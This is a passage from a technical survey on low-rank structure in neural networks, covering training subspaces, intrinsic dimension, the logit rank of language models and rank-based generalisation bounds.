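Two other studies help separate the roles of steep and flat directions. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that random movement in the dominant subspace moves SGD towards regions of lower curvature, even though it does little to reduce the loss directly. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) predict that near a minimum the weights stay confined in steep directions but keep drifting in nearly flat ones, and their measurements on vision and language models agree. A training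 path can therefore spread widely in directions that contribute little to the gradient.

Momentum and Adam move the weights even more strongly along the bulk. Song and colleagues measured the effective step size in each subspace for a transformer trained on 1,000 sentences. It was 0.01 in both subspaces for plain gradient descent, but for Adam with momentum it averaged 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the dominant subspace.

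In some simple models, learning does happen in the dominant subspace. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, study a one-layer classifier trained on tight Gaussian clusters, one per class. They prove that the weights, as well as the gradient, soon lie close to the dominant subspace. This subspace is close to the span of the cluster centres, so the data determine its few directions.

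Their results also cover a two-layer network on a harder task, where the alignment occurs even if SGD ends at a poor classifier. But in these models nearly everything the classifier can learn lies in the dominant subspace. Song and colleagues showed experimentally that this is not true of the networks they tested.

### Training inside a random subspace

Intrinsic-dimension experiments ask how many trainable directions a network needs. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use the following procedure for a network with D parameters:

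1. Draw random initial parameters θ₀ and freeze them.
2. Draw d random directions in parameter space, as the columns of a D × d matrix P, and freeze them too.
3. Set the parameters to θ₀ + Pz and train only the d numbers in z, starting from zero.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. The smallest such d is the intrinsic dimension.

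They illustrate the idea with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, so a random subspace almost always contains a solution once it has ten dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10.

For a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters on MNIST, Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of the parameters. For LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 parameters, it was about 290. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.1, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Most of the extra parameters therefore increased the number of equivalent solutions without making one harder to find.

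When Li and colleagues required the full performance of ordinary training instead of 90% of it, the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as large as D.

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) applied the method to fine-tuning, starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones. By training only 200 numbers, they brought the language model RoBERTa to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on a task of recognising paraphrases. The result describes the last stage of training, because ordinary pretraining had already adjusted all the parameters. (Such small dimensions are also the basis of some compression bounds on the generalisation gap.)

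These experiments do not show that ordinary training stays in a small subspace. In the example with ten sums, ordinary gradient descent does stay in a ten-dimensional subspace, because the gradient is always constant within each group. But the experiment uses a different, random ten-dimensional subspace, which captures on average only 1% of the squared length of any given direction in the 1,000-dimensional space. The random subspace contains a solution because solutions are plentiful, not because ordinary training would go there.

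Several different subspaces can also work for the same network. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) classifies directions by how much a small change to the initial weights affects the final ones. Training in a subspace of about 750 dimensions in which such changes grow did not much harm the test loss. Nor did training in a separate subspace of about 1,000 dimensions in which they shrink. In the remaining directions, where the changes pass through training almost unaltered, SGD made no progress. (The paper calls these directions the bulk too, but they are not the bulk of the Hessian.)

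A network can be trained in a much smaller subspace if the subspace is chosen from earlier training paths rather than at random. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 15 dimensions chosen this way were enough to train a small residual network on CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. This does not contradict their own result, because those 15 dimensions did not span the dominant subspace of the Hessian.

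The measured dimension also depends on where training starts. *The Goldilocks Zone* reports that the success of training in random low-dimensional subspaces depends on how much they overlap with a favourable region of parameter space. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the network, the task, the starting point and the chosen threshold.

### Low-dimensional paths and full-rank changes

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, measured the path of ordinary training in small transformers that exhibit grokking. Each network simultaneously learned to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. Xu tested three network sizes, from 315,427 to 2,209,059 parameters, with five strengths of weight decay. All 15 combinations eventually generalised.

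Xu saved the weights repeatedly during training, subtracted the initial weights from each copy, and found the principal components of the differences, which are the directions that account for most of the movement. He then rebuilt each final network by adding to its initial weights only the part of the total change that lay along the first few components. Two to six components were enough to keep 95% of the full network's accuracy on every task. Keeping 99% took between 3 and 16 components in 13 of the 15 settings and more than 30 in the other two.

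The changes in individual matrices were not low-rank. On average, it took 44% to 52% of the singular directions to capture 90% of a change's squared Frobenius norm. Xu also rebuilt the networks with the change in each matrix cut to rank 64. The table shows the accuracy of the medium-sized network, whose layers have width 128, under both methods.

| Weight decay | Five components of the path | Each matrix change cut to rank 64 |
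|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 86.9% |
| 0.2 | 94.4% | 66.0% |
| 0.3 | 98.4% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 28.5% |
| 1.0 | 98.5% | 3.3% |

The two results are compatible because a path's dimension does not determine the rank of the matrix change. Suppose a 128 × 128 matrix changes by s times the identity matrix while s grows from 0 to 1. The path is a straight line, so it has one dimension, but the change has rank 128. Conversely, a matrix can have rank 1 at every moment and still follow a path with many dimensions if the single direction spanned by its columns keeps changing.

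Weight decay probably produces much of this pattern. With Xu's learning rate of 0.001 and the weakest decay of 0.1, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step, in addition to applying the gradient update. The smallest network needed about 157,000 steps to generalise, enough to shrink the contribution of its initial weights by a factor of more than six million. Removing the initial weights moves the network along a straight line through parameter space, but it changes every singular direction of every matrix because the initial matrices are random and full-rank.

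The final weights can therefore have low rank even when their change since initialisation does not. This would reconcile Xu's measurements with those of Yunis and colleagues, who found low-rank weights after grokking on a similar task. It would also explain why the rank-64 networks failed, since cutting the change to rank 64 leaves some of the initial randomness in place. Stronger decay leaves smaller learned weights alongside that randomness, which fits the steep fall in the last column.

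The low dimension of the path is also less surprising because a few components would capture most of the movement of a random walk too. Xu's first component accounted for 90% to 97% of the variance of the saved weights. For a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions, measured from its starting point, the first component accounts for 8/π², or about 81%, and the first five for about 96%. Xu's paths are therefore more concentrated than a random walk.

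The five components also do not make the network smaller, because each has as many entries as the network has parameters. Xu could compute them only from a completed run, so the experiment describes the path that training took but does not show that training could have found the same solution if confined to five directions chosen in advance.

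## Measurements of outputs in language models

The two-layer example of Varre and colleagues showed that networks that compute the same function can have weights of very different rank, so low rank in a model's outputs has to be measured separately. A language model outputs one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

### The limit set by the hidden width

A language model turns the text so far, called the context, into a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. Its last layer stores a vector wₖ for each token k, and the token's logit is the dot product wₖ·h. The logits for many contexts form a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. It is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) shows that the limit is d + 1 if the last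 layer also adds a fixed bias to each token's logit.

If a model has a hidden width of 2,560 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, all its logit vectors lie in a 2,560-dimensional subspace of the 100,000-dimensional logit space. This is true for any weights, trained or random. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. In their *ReFoRM Reading Group* slides, Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) quote a team that used this low-rank structure to work out the exact hidden width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

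Yang and colleagues, who described the bottleneck in 2017, suspected that natural language needs a higher rank than the bottleneck allows. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested this on about 84,000 contexts from the training text of the Pythia language models. Izzo counted which tokens followed each context, then fitted a logit matrix of rank 2,560 to these frequencies with no other constraint. This matrix matched the frequencies far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The bottleneck therefore does not explain the models' errors on these contexts.

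The result suggests that the regularity of language keeps the rank low, but it covers only single tokens and a limited sample. Pretraining involves about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would hold with many more contexts. Some contexts are also easy to fit for a reason unrelated to language. If each context is followed by only one token, rank 2 is enough for any number of contexts, because the token vectors can be placed around a circle and each context can have a long vector pointing towards the right token.

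### The extended logit matrix

The bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study longer continuations using what they call the extended logit matrix. Each row corresponds to a history (the beginning of a text), and each column to a future (a continuation) paired with a token. Each entry is the token's logit after the model reads the history and then the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the columns cover all futures up to some length, a history's row contains everything needed to generate a continuation of that length.

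The softmax bottleneck does not limit the rank of the extended logit matrix. Suppose a model has a hidden width of 1, so each context has a single number c and the logits are c times a fixed nonzero vector. Take 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures, pair them off, and let c be 1 when a history is followed by its paired future and 0 otherwise. The values of c form a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, so the extended logit matrix has rank 1,000. Golowich and colleagues make a similar argument about the worst case, which does not establish the rank in real models.

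Their experiments also suggest that the extended matrix contains more information than the next-token logits. They approximated the rows of 50 target histories from Wikipedia as weighted sums of the rows of other histories, then tested whether the same weights predicted the model's behaviour over the next 15 tokens. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) under p, where p is the model's distribution and q is the approximation's. The total error was 2.85 with weights fitted to the extended matrix, and 10.79 with weights fitted only to the next-token logits. The second set of weights did well on the first token but much worse on later ones.

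### How fast the singular values fall

Golowich and colleagues measured four transformers and Mamba-1.4b, a state space model. They used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and most of the histories were between 50 and 200 characters long. For each future they kept only its 50 most likely next tokens, which still left about five billion matrix entries. In smaller matrices, keeping 200 tokens or 50 random ones gave similar results.

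The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The fit leaves out the largest singular value. Mehrotra and colleagues list exponents twice as large because theirs describe the squares of the singular values. The last column of the table is calculated from each α for a matrix with 10,000 singular values, again without the largest.

| Model | Exponent α | Share of squared singular values in the top 100 |
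|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 62% |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 67% |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 68% |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 68% |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 70% |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 | 25% |

These matrices are only loosely low-rank. For OLMo-7b, the top 100 of 10,000 directions account for 62% of the sum of squares, and reaching 90% takes about 2,600 directions.

If the singular values decay as a power law with an exponent above ½, the sum of their squares converges as the matrix grows. For any given relative error, a fixed rank is then enough, however large the matrix becomes. If the exponent is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The exponent is above ½ for all the trained models and below ½ for the untrained one.

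A fixed rank can still be large. If the power law continued forever, capturing 90% of the squared total would take about 4 million directions with Llama-1b's exponent and about 44 trillion with OLMo-7b's. The exponents are close enough to ½ that small changes in them matter, and Golowich and colleagues note that the exponents tend to fall slightly as the numbers of histories and futures increase. They still expect the power law to hold for much larger matrices, because it changed little between submatrices whose sizes differed by a factor of 16.

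*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sorts the logits within a single context and fits a simple curve to them. The fit generally improved as it included more tokens, but so did the fit to random numbers, so a good fit alone is not evidence of learned structure. For the extended logit matrix, the difference between the trained and untrained models is therefore better evidence than a close power-law fit.

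### Why the predicted probabilities can still be close

A low-rank approximation of the logits that misses a third of their sum of squares can still predict probabilities well, because most logits hardly affect the probabilities. Suppose an approximation makes one token's logit too high by 1 and gets the rest right. The squared logit error is 1 whatever the token's probability, but the KL divergence is about 0.12 if that probability is ½ and about 0.00007 if it is 0.0001.

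The absolute size of the error matters too. Golowich and colleagues prove that the KL divergence for a context is at most half the sum of the squared errors in its logits. If the logits vary little, even a large relative error produces only a small KL divergence.

They therefore also measured the KL divergence between each model and its low-rank approximations, averaged over all pairs of histories and futures. The divergence fell roughly as a power of the rank for ranks from 5 to 500, and the curves were similar for matrices of different sizes. The calculation covers only the 50 selected tokens per future, so it does not test the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary.

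In OLMo-7b, the history still affects the predictions after the model has read an unrelated future, and a modest number of directions captures part of this effect. As a comparison, Golowich and colleagues predicted each next token from the future alone, which gave a larger error than the low-rank approximations. This result counts against the simple explanation that the matrix has low rank because the model mostly ignores the history, which would make all rows nearly the same and the matrix close to rank 1.

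### Changes during pretraining

The same team measured the error of the low-rank approximations for OLMo-1b at checkpoints from the start of pretraining to beyond 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. The error dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value.

After the early drop, further training adds structure that does not fit into the leading directions, so the model does not become steadily simpler. This resembles sequential learning in linear networks, but no experiment has shown that the same mechanism causes both.

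### An equivalent recurrent model

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over texts of a fixed length can be written as a simple recurrent model with a state of d numbers if and only if its extended logit matrix has rank at most d wherever the text is split into history and future. At each position, the recurrent model multiplies the state by a matrix to get the logits, draws a token from their softmax, which is the model's only nonlinearity, and multiplies the state by another matrix that depends on the token and the position.

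For example, suppose a model has only the tokens "yes" and "no". The logit of "yes" is the number of times "yes" has occurred so far, and the logit of "no" is minus that number. The state is (1, c), where c is the count. Reading "yes" changes it to (1, c + 1), which is a linear operation, and reading "no" leaves it unchanged. If "yes" occurs a times in the history and b times in the future, its logit is a + b. For a and b from 0 to 2, the matrix of these logits has rows (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), so its rank is 2, and the rank stays at 2 for any larger range of counts.

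The theorem concerns exact rank, but real models have low rank only approximately. The theorem also depends on using logits. In real models, the matrix of probabilities of whole continuations is not close to low rank. Different histories lead to almost entirely different continuations, so their rows barely overlap.

### Learning such a model from queries

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with approximately low logit rank. The running time and number of queries are polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size and text length, and do not depend on the number of parameters in the original model.

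The algorithm must be able to request the next-token logits for any text it chooses. Samples of text alone are not enough, because even models of logit rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, which computer scientists widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In this problem, the learner must find a hidden subset of bits from examples labelled by whether the subset contains an odd or even number of ones, with some of the labels wrong.

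The algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures. It writes each new history as a weighted sum of basis histories that agrees with it on the test futures, then samples more futures to check whether the agreement still holds. If a check fails, it adds the failing future to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the test set had missed, so there are at most d failures per position, up to logarithmic factors. Computing the weights one position at a time could make them grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together and limits their size.

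Real models do not yet meet the theorem's conditions, which require the average logit error of the low-rank approximation to be smaller than an inverse polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. Golowich and colleagues found that the error in OLMo2-1b falls only as about rank^(−0.1), so halving it requires a rank about 1,000 times larger. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable text, but it included faulty phrases such as "still soundly looked down the newspaper", written about a baby bear.

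This guarantee limits the difference between a copy and an existing model. Unlike a generalisation bound, it does not limit either model's error in predicting new human text.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear structure of logits to explain how a dataset can teach a model traits that are not visible in individual examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that these effects transfer to different models.

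### Language or the optimiser?

The untrained OLMo-1b has the same architecture as the trained one, but the singular values of its logit matrix decay much more slowly, so training creates the low-rank structure. Training combines an optimiser, usually some weight decay, and a large amount of text, and Mehrotra and colleagues list why low logit rank arises in pretraining as an open question.

Some evidence suggests that the low-rank structure comes from the training text. Besides Izzo's fit to next-token frequencies, Golowich and colleagues found that the leading directions of the extended logit matrix overlap substantially between all pairs of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers. The relations between histories that one model learns therefore partly hold in the others. But these models learned from similar kinds of text, and the comparison did not vary the optimiser separately.

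Izzo compared Pythia models trained with different random seeds and data orders. At the two largest sizes compared, the models' outputs differed less from one another than from the frequencies in the training text. The models therefore share a systematic deviation from the data, which could come from the architecture, the optimiser or both.

The implicit bias of training could also strongly affect the extended matrix, because most of its entries pair a history with a future from an unrelated document. Such pairs hardly ever occur in the training text, so the data do not directly determine their logits and the model must extrapolate.

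Researchers could separate these causes using synthetic text generated from recurrent models of the kind described above, some with a small state and others with a state so large that their singular values fall more slowly than i^(−½). They could train the same transformer on each kind of text with SGD, AdamW and Muon, with and without weight decay, and compare the exponents at equal loss on new text. If the exponent varied with the source of the text but hardly changed with the optimiser, the regularity of the text would be the main cause. If the transformer's singular values fell faster than those of the source, and the difference depended on the optimiser, the optimiser would be adding a low-rank bias. Unlike with natural language, researchers would know the correct logits for every combination of history and future, including those that never occur in training.

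## Generalisation bounds that use the rank of the weights

Low-rank weight matrices have fewer free parameters than entries, so networks with such matrices represent a smaller class of functions. Theorists can use this restriction to derive an upper bound on the generalisation gap.

### From a class of functions to a bound

The usual proof starts with a class of functions that contains the trained network, and uses the size of the class to bound the generalisation gap for every function in it at once. The bound therefore holds for the trained network, whatever algorithm found it. Theorists call this approach uniform convergence.

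The simplest case is a class of K functions with a loss between 0 and 1. For one function chosen in advance, the chance that its average loss on N random examples is more than ε below its expected loss is at most e^(−2Nε²). The chance that this happens to any of the K functions is at most K times as large. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

√((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

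With a million functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.014. The Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln K is about 37 million and the limit is about 19. A gap of 19 is impossible when the loss never exceeds 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

Networks with real-valued weights form infinite classes, so theorists replace ln K with other measures of size:

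- The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a distance ε of one of them on the data. Its logarithm plays the role of ln K. For a class with D free parameters, this logarithm is roughly proportional to D, so the bound on the gap is of order √(D/N).
- The Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Give each input xᵢ a random sign of 1 or −1, and find the function f in the class with the largest average of sign times f(xᵢ). The complexity is the expected value of this largest average.
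- The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of inputs for which, with a suitable threshold for each input, functions in the class can produce every combination of values above and below the thresholds.

The class of all Inception networks of this size can fit random labels, so its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum. A useful class must exclude the networks that memorise. A limit on rank might exclude them, since Yunis and colleagues found higher rank in networks trained on random labels.

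Rank affects these bounds most directly through the number of free parameters. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, it can be written as the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix, which have 20,000 entries in total. (The exact number of degrees of freedom is 19,900, because different pairs of factors can have the same product.) With N = 50,000 examples, a bound that scales as √(D/N), where D is the number of parameters, falls from 4.5 to 0.63, ignoring constants and logarithms.

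### Bounds that do not mention width

Even at rank 10, the number of free parameters grows with the width of the layer. Limits on norms can remove this dependence, as they do for a linear function w·x. If w has length at most M and the N inputs have length at most B, the Rademacher complexity is at most MB/√N, whatever the number of dimensions. This is because the w that best fits the random signs points along the sum of the signed inputs, which has a typical length of at most B√N because the inputs partly cancel.

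Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, proved a similar bound for deep ReLU networks by "peeling" off one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the complexity by its Frobenius norm. The width drops out because, for a given Frobenius norm, the worst case puts all of a layer's weight on a single neuron. Removing the ReLU costs another factor of 2, so an earlier version of this proof ended with a factor of 2^L for L layers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir apply an exponential function before peeling and a logarithm afterwards, which reduces this factor to about √L. For a network with one output, the Rademacher complexity is at most

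B · (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ / √N,

where the norms are Frobenius norms. With ten layers, the factor for depth is 4.7 instead of 1,024.

The product of norms can add a much larger factor to the bound. A rank-r matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1 has a spectral norm (its largest singular value) of 1, but a Frobenius norm of √r. With L such layers, the product of their Frobenius norms is r^(L/2), so the number of examples needed grows as r^L, which is 10¹⁰ for ten layers of rank 10. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir acknowledge that bounded products are a strong assumption in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer gives a factor of 2^L.

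The squared product of Frobenius norms equals the squared product of spectral norms times the product of the layers' stable ranks. If the spectral norms are 1, the product of Frobenius norms therefore grows exponentially with depth unless the stable ranks approach 1 as the network gets deeper. The stable ranks do approach 1 in the smallest-norm regression networks of Timor and colleagues. In the earlier example, each of k′ layers has a Frobenius norm of at most 4^(3/k′), so the product is at most 64 at any depth. But even with inputs of length 1, 30 layers and 50,000 examples, the complexity bound is about 2.1.

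A further theorem uses low rank to remove the remaining factor of √L. Suppose that in a 100-layer network, the product of the Frobenius norms is 64 times the product of the spectral norms. At least one layer must then have a Frobenius norm at most 64^(1/100), or about 1.04, times its spectral norm. This layer is almost rank 1, and replacing it with a rank-1 matrix changes the network's output only moderately. The output of a rank-1 layer is determined by a single number, so the layers after it compute a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. The resulting bound does not depend on width or depth if the products of norms stay bounded. However, it falls only as N^(−1/4) rather than N^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times as many.

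Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir also prove that bounds based only on norms cannot avoid a product over the layers in general. For more than one layer, their proof uses an unusual activation function that does not act on each neuron separately. If only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity can also grow as the square root of the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the norms in size-independent bounds can be arbitrarily larger than the spectral norm. For a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, the Frobenius norm is about 32 times the spectral norm. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the product bound by using both the Frobenius and spectral norms of each layer.

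### Between counting parameters and measuring norms

Real weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, so counting their free parameters may not help, while norm-based bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, combine the two approaches. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the generalisation gap of a fully connected network is

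b√(ln(1/δ)/N) + b√(L³/N) + b(KL)^(p/(p+2)) · √(L/N) · R,

where R² is the sum over the layers of

S^(2q/(q+2)) · s^(2/(q+2)) · w^(1 + q/(q+2)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of examples, L the number of layers and δ the probability that the bound fails.
- b is the largest possible loss, and K limits how fast the loss can change with the network's outputs. For a common classification loss that also penalises correct answers with a margin below γ, b is 1 and K is 2/γ.
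- S is the length of the longest input times the spectral norms of all the layers and the maximum slopes of their activation functions. It is an upper limit on the size of the output.
- q is a number between 0 and 2 that we can choose separately for each layer, and p is the largest of these choices.
- s is a soft version of the layer's rank. Divide each singular value by the largest, raise the results to the power q and add them up.
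- w is the layer's number of inputs plus its number of outputs.

The choice of q determines how much the bound depends on rank, norms and width.

| q | Soft rank s | Exponent of S | Exponent of s | Exponent of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rank | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Nuclear norm divided by largest singular value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | Stable rank | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With q = 0 for every layer, the bound depends on the number of free parameters, and on the norms only through logarithms. Increasing q reduces the contribution of small singular values but increases that of S. The bound holds for all values of q simultaneously, so after training we can choose the values that make it tightest.

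The proof splits the singular values of each matrix at a threshold τ. If the singular values raised to the power q add up to A, at most A/τ^q of them can exceed τ. For diag(9, 4, 1, 0) with q = ½, A is 6, so at most four singular values can exceed 2 (two do). The part above the threshold has low rank, so its covering number depends on how many free parameters it has. The part below has a small norm, so a norm-based argument bounds its covering number. Choosing the best τ produces the exponents in the table.

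To see when approximate low rank helps, suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 layer has ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01. If all layers use the same q, the factors K and L in front of R act like a larger S, so we can combine all three as T = K·L·S. The last three columns give the layer's contribution to R², including these factors.

| q | Soft rank | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 million | 2.00 million | 2.00 million |
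| 0.5 | 109 | 0.39 million | 0.98 million | 2.46 million |
| 1 | 19.9 | 0.19 million | 0.86 million | 3.99 million |
| 2 | 10.1 | 0.28 million | 2.84 million | 28.4 million |

Ignoring the small singular values reduces the contribution about tenfold when T is 1, but when T is 100, the best of these choices is q = 0, which counts all 1,000 directions and so gives no reduction from the approximate low rank. A product of spectral norms over many layers can easily exceed 100. Ledent and colleagues therefore prove a second version that replaces part of the product with the sizes of the activations on the training data, which are usually much smaller. They also extend both versions to convolutional networks, where each filter counts only once, no matter how many patches it processes.

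The theorem also lets us subtract a fixed reference matrix from each layer before calculating its soft rank. If the reference is the initial weights, the bound depends on the rank of the update instead of the rank of the weights. Ledent and colleagues say that their bounds are typically better with a reference of zero, even though updates are often closer to low rank than the weights are.

If every layer has width W and exact rank r, setting q to 0 gives a sample requirement of about W·r·L², compared with W²·L² when counting all parameters. In a deep linear network, only the rank of the product of the weight matrices matters. With q = 2/L, the exponent that weight decay produces, the requirement approaches this rank times the total number of inputs and outputs as depth grows. For 1,000 inputs, 100 classes and rank 10, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a full matrix. An earlier norm-based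 bound has an additional factor of L³, so it loses the benefit of low rank as depth increases.

The bound depends on the width for every choice of q, so it is not dimension-free. In the cases considered here, the dimension-free bounds contain a product of Frobenius norms, and the bounds that use rank to avoid this product still depend on the width.

### Other bounds for low-rank layers

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, 2024) uses a different way to stop the ranks from multiplying. It shows that the definition of complexity used in peeling cannot distinguish a rank-1 matrix from a full-rank one with the same spectral norm, because the definition depends only on how far the matrix can stretch one vector, and a rank-1 matrix can stretch it just as far. The paper therefore uses a definition that assigns separate random numbers to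 each output of a layer.

A chain rule then bounds the complexity one layer at a time. Each layer adds a term that depends on how far apart the outputs of two networks in the class can be. This distance depends on the smallest rank among the layers so far, because no later layer can restore a dimension that an earlier one has removed from the matrix acting on a given input. For layers of rank r and width h, the resulting complexity bound is of order

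C^L · L · r · √(h/N)

times the length of the inputs and the product of the spectral norms.

The constant C comes from the chain rule and is the bound's main weakness. Ledent and colleagues estimate that C is at least 11, which makes the factor C^L at least about 26 billion for ten layers. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a better proof could remove this factor, just as better proofs removed the factor of 2^L from norm-based bounds.

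They also argue that neural collapse improves generalisation bounds, because a rank-1 layer simplifies the layers after it, as in the depth-independent bound above. This one-variable argument works for two classes, where collapsed layers have rank 1, but does not apply directly to ten classes, where they have rank 9.

Chen and colleagues use their theorem on weight decay and the pseudo-dimension to bound the generalisation gap. For a two-layer ReLU network with n inputs and m hidden neurons, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order mn·ln m. If the first layer has rank k, we can write it as the product of two thin matrices, which reduces this limit to order (m + n)k·ln m. For rank 1 or 2, the bound on the gap therefore falls from about √(mn·ln m·ln N/N) to √((m + n)·ln m·ln N/N), where N is the number of training examples.

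Their MNIST network has 784 inputs and 32,768 hidden neurons, and was trained on 9,000 images. Ignoring constants, these formulas give about 520 for a full-rank layer and 19 for a low-rank one, so even the improved bound is vacuous. The improved bound also relies on the theorem's assumption that every batch gradient is exactly zero, which almost never holds. The paper does not derive a generalisation bound from the version of the theorem for small gradients.

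In the experiment on Californian house prices, the generalisation gap was smallest at a weight decay of 0.05, although the stable rank came close to 1 only at weight decays of 0.1 and above. Stronger weight decay also raised the training error, so a smaller gap did not necessarily mean better predictions.

### What the bounds give in numbers

The table shows roughly how many examples it takes for each bound to fall to 1, ignoring logarithms and all constants except C, for a network with ten layers of width 1,000. Each layer has ten singular values of 1 and the rest are zero, and the inputs have length 1. The table includes an earlier bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, which adds the layers' stable ranks instead of multiplying them.

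| Bound | Sample requirement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir | L·r^L | 10¹¹ |
| Counting all parameters | L²·h² | 10⁸ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | L³·r·h | 10⁷ |
| Pinto and colleagues, if C = 1 | L²·r²·h | 10⁷ |
| Pinto and colleagues, if C = 11 | 11^(2L)·L²·r²·h | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| Ledent and colleagues, q = 0 | 2L²·r·h | 2 × 10⁶ |

Using the rank, the bound requires two million examples. This is 50 times fewer than counting all parameters would require, but still 40 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

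Ledent and colleagues tested how their bound changes with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they trained networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 neurons. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. As width increased, the generalisation gap stayed about the same, and their bound grew more slowly than the other bounds.

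For CIFAR-10, Ledent and colleagues used three convolutional and five fully connected layers, limited every spectral norm to 1, and trained one network at each width from 100 to 1,000. With moderate values of q, their bound grew with width up to about 300, stayed roughly constant up to 700 and grew again beyond 800. The parameter-counting bound grew steadily throughout. When they chose q to minimise the bound for the widest network, q was 0 for most convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones. They attribute this difference to the larger spectral norms of convolutional layers and the clearer low-rank structure of fully connected ones.

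These results suggest that the bound tracks the effect of width better than a parameter count does. But both experiments deliberately encouraged low rank or kept norms small, and the plotted values leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The complete theorem multiplies R by 480(b + 1)·ln N/√N, among other factors. For 50,000 examples and a maximum loss of 1, this factor alone is about 46. Even if all the other factors were 1, the product would fall below 1 only with about 360 million examples.

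None of these rank-based bounds gives a non-trivial number for a realistic network. Ledent and colleagues call their own bounds vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively, and they leave residual networks and transformers to future work. Pinto and colleagues similarly write that bounds based on products of Frobenius norms are usually orders of magnitude larger than the actual gap in dense networks. (Some bounds based on compressing the network do give non-trivial numbers.)

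### Low-rank weights or low-rank activations

Rank-based bounds require low-rank weights, but in many measurements the activations, rather than the weights, have low rank. For a network with nearly full-rank weights, such as the vision transformer that Yu and Wu measured, these bounds are little better than bounds that count all parameters.

Ledent and colleagues point out a partial fix for when a layer's inputs on the training data lie in an r-dimensional subspace. We can project the inputs onto that subspace before applying the weight matrix W. The combined matrix has rank at most r and gives the same outputs on the training data. We can choose the subspace after seeing the data because the bound covers all matrices of rank r at once.

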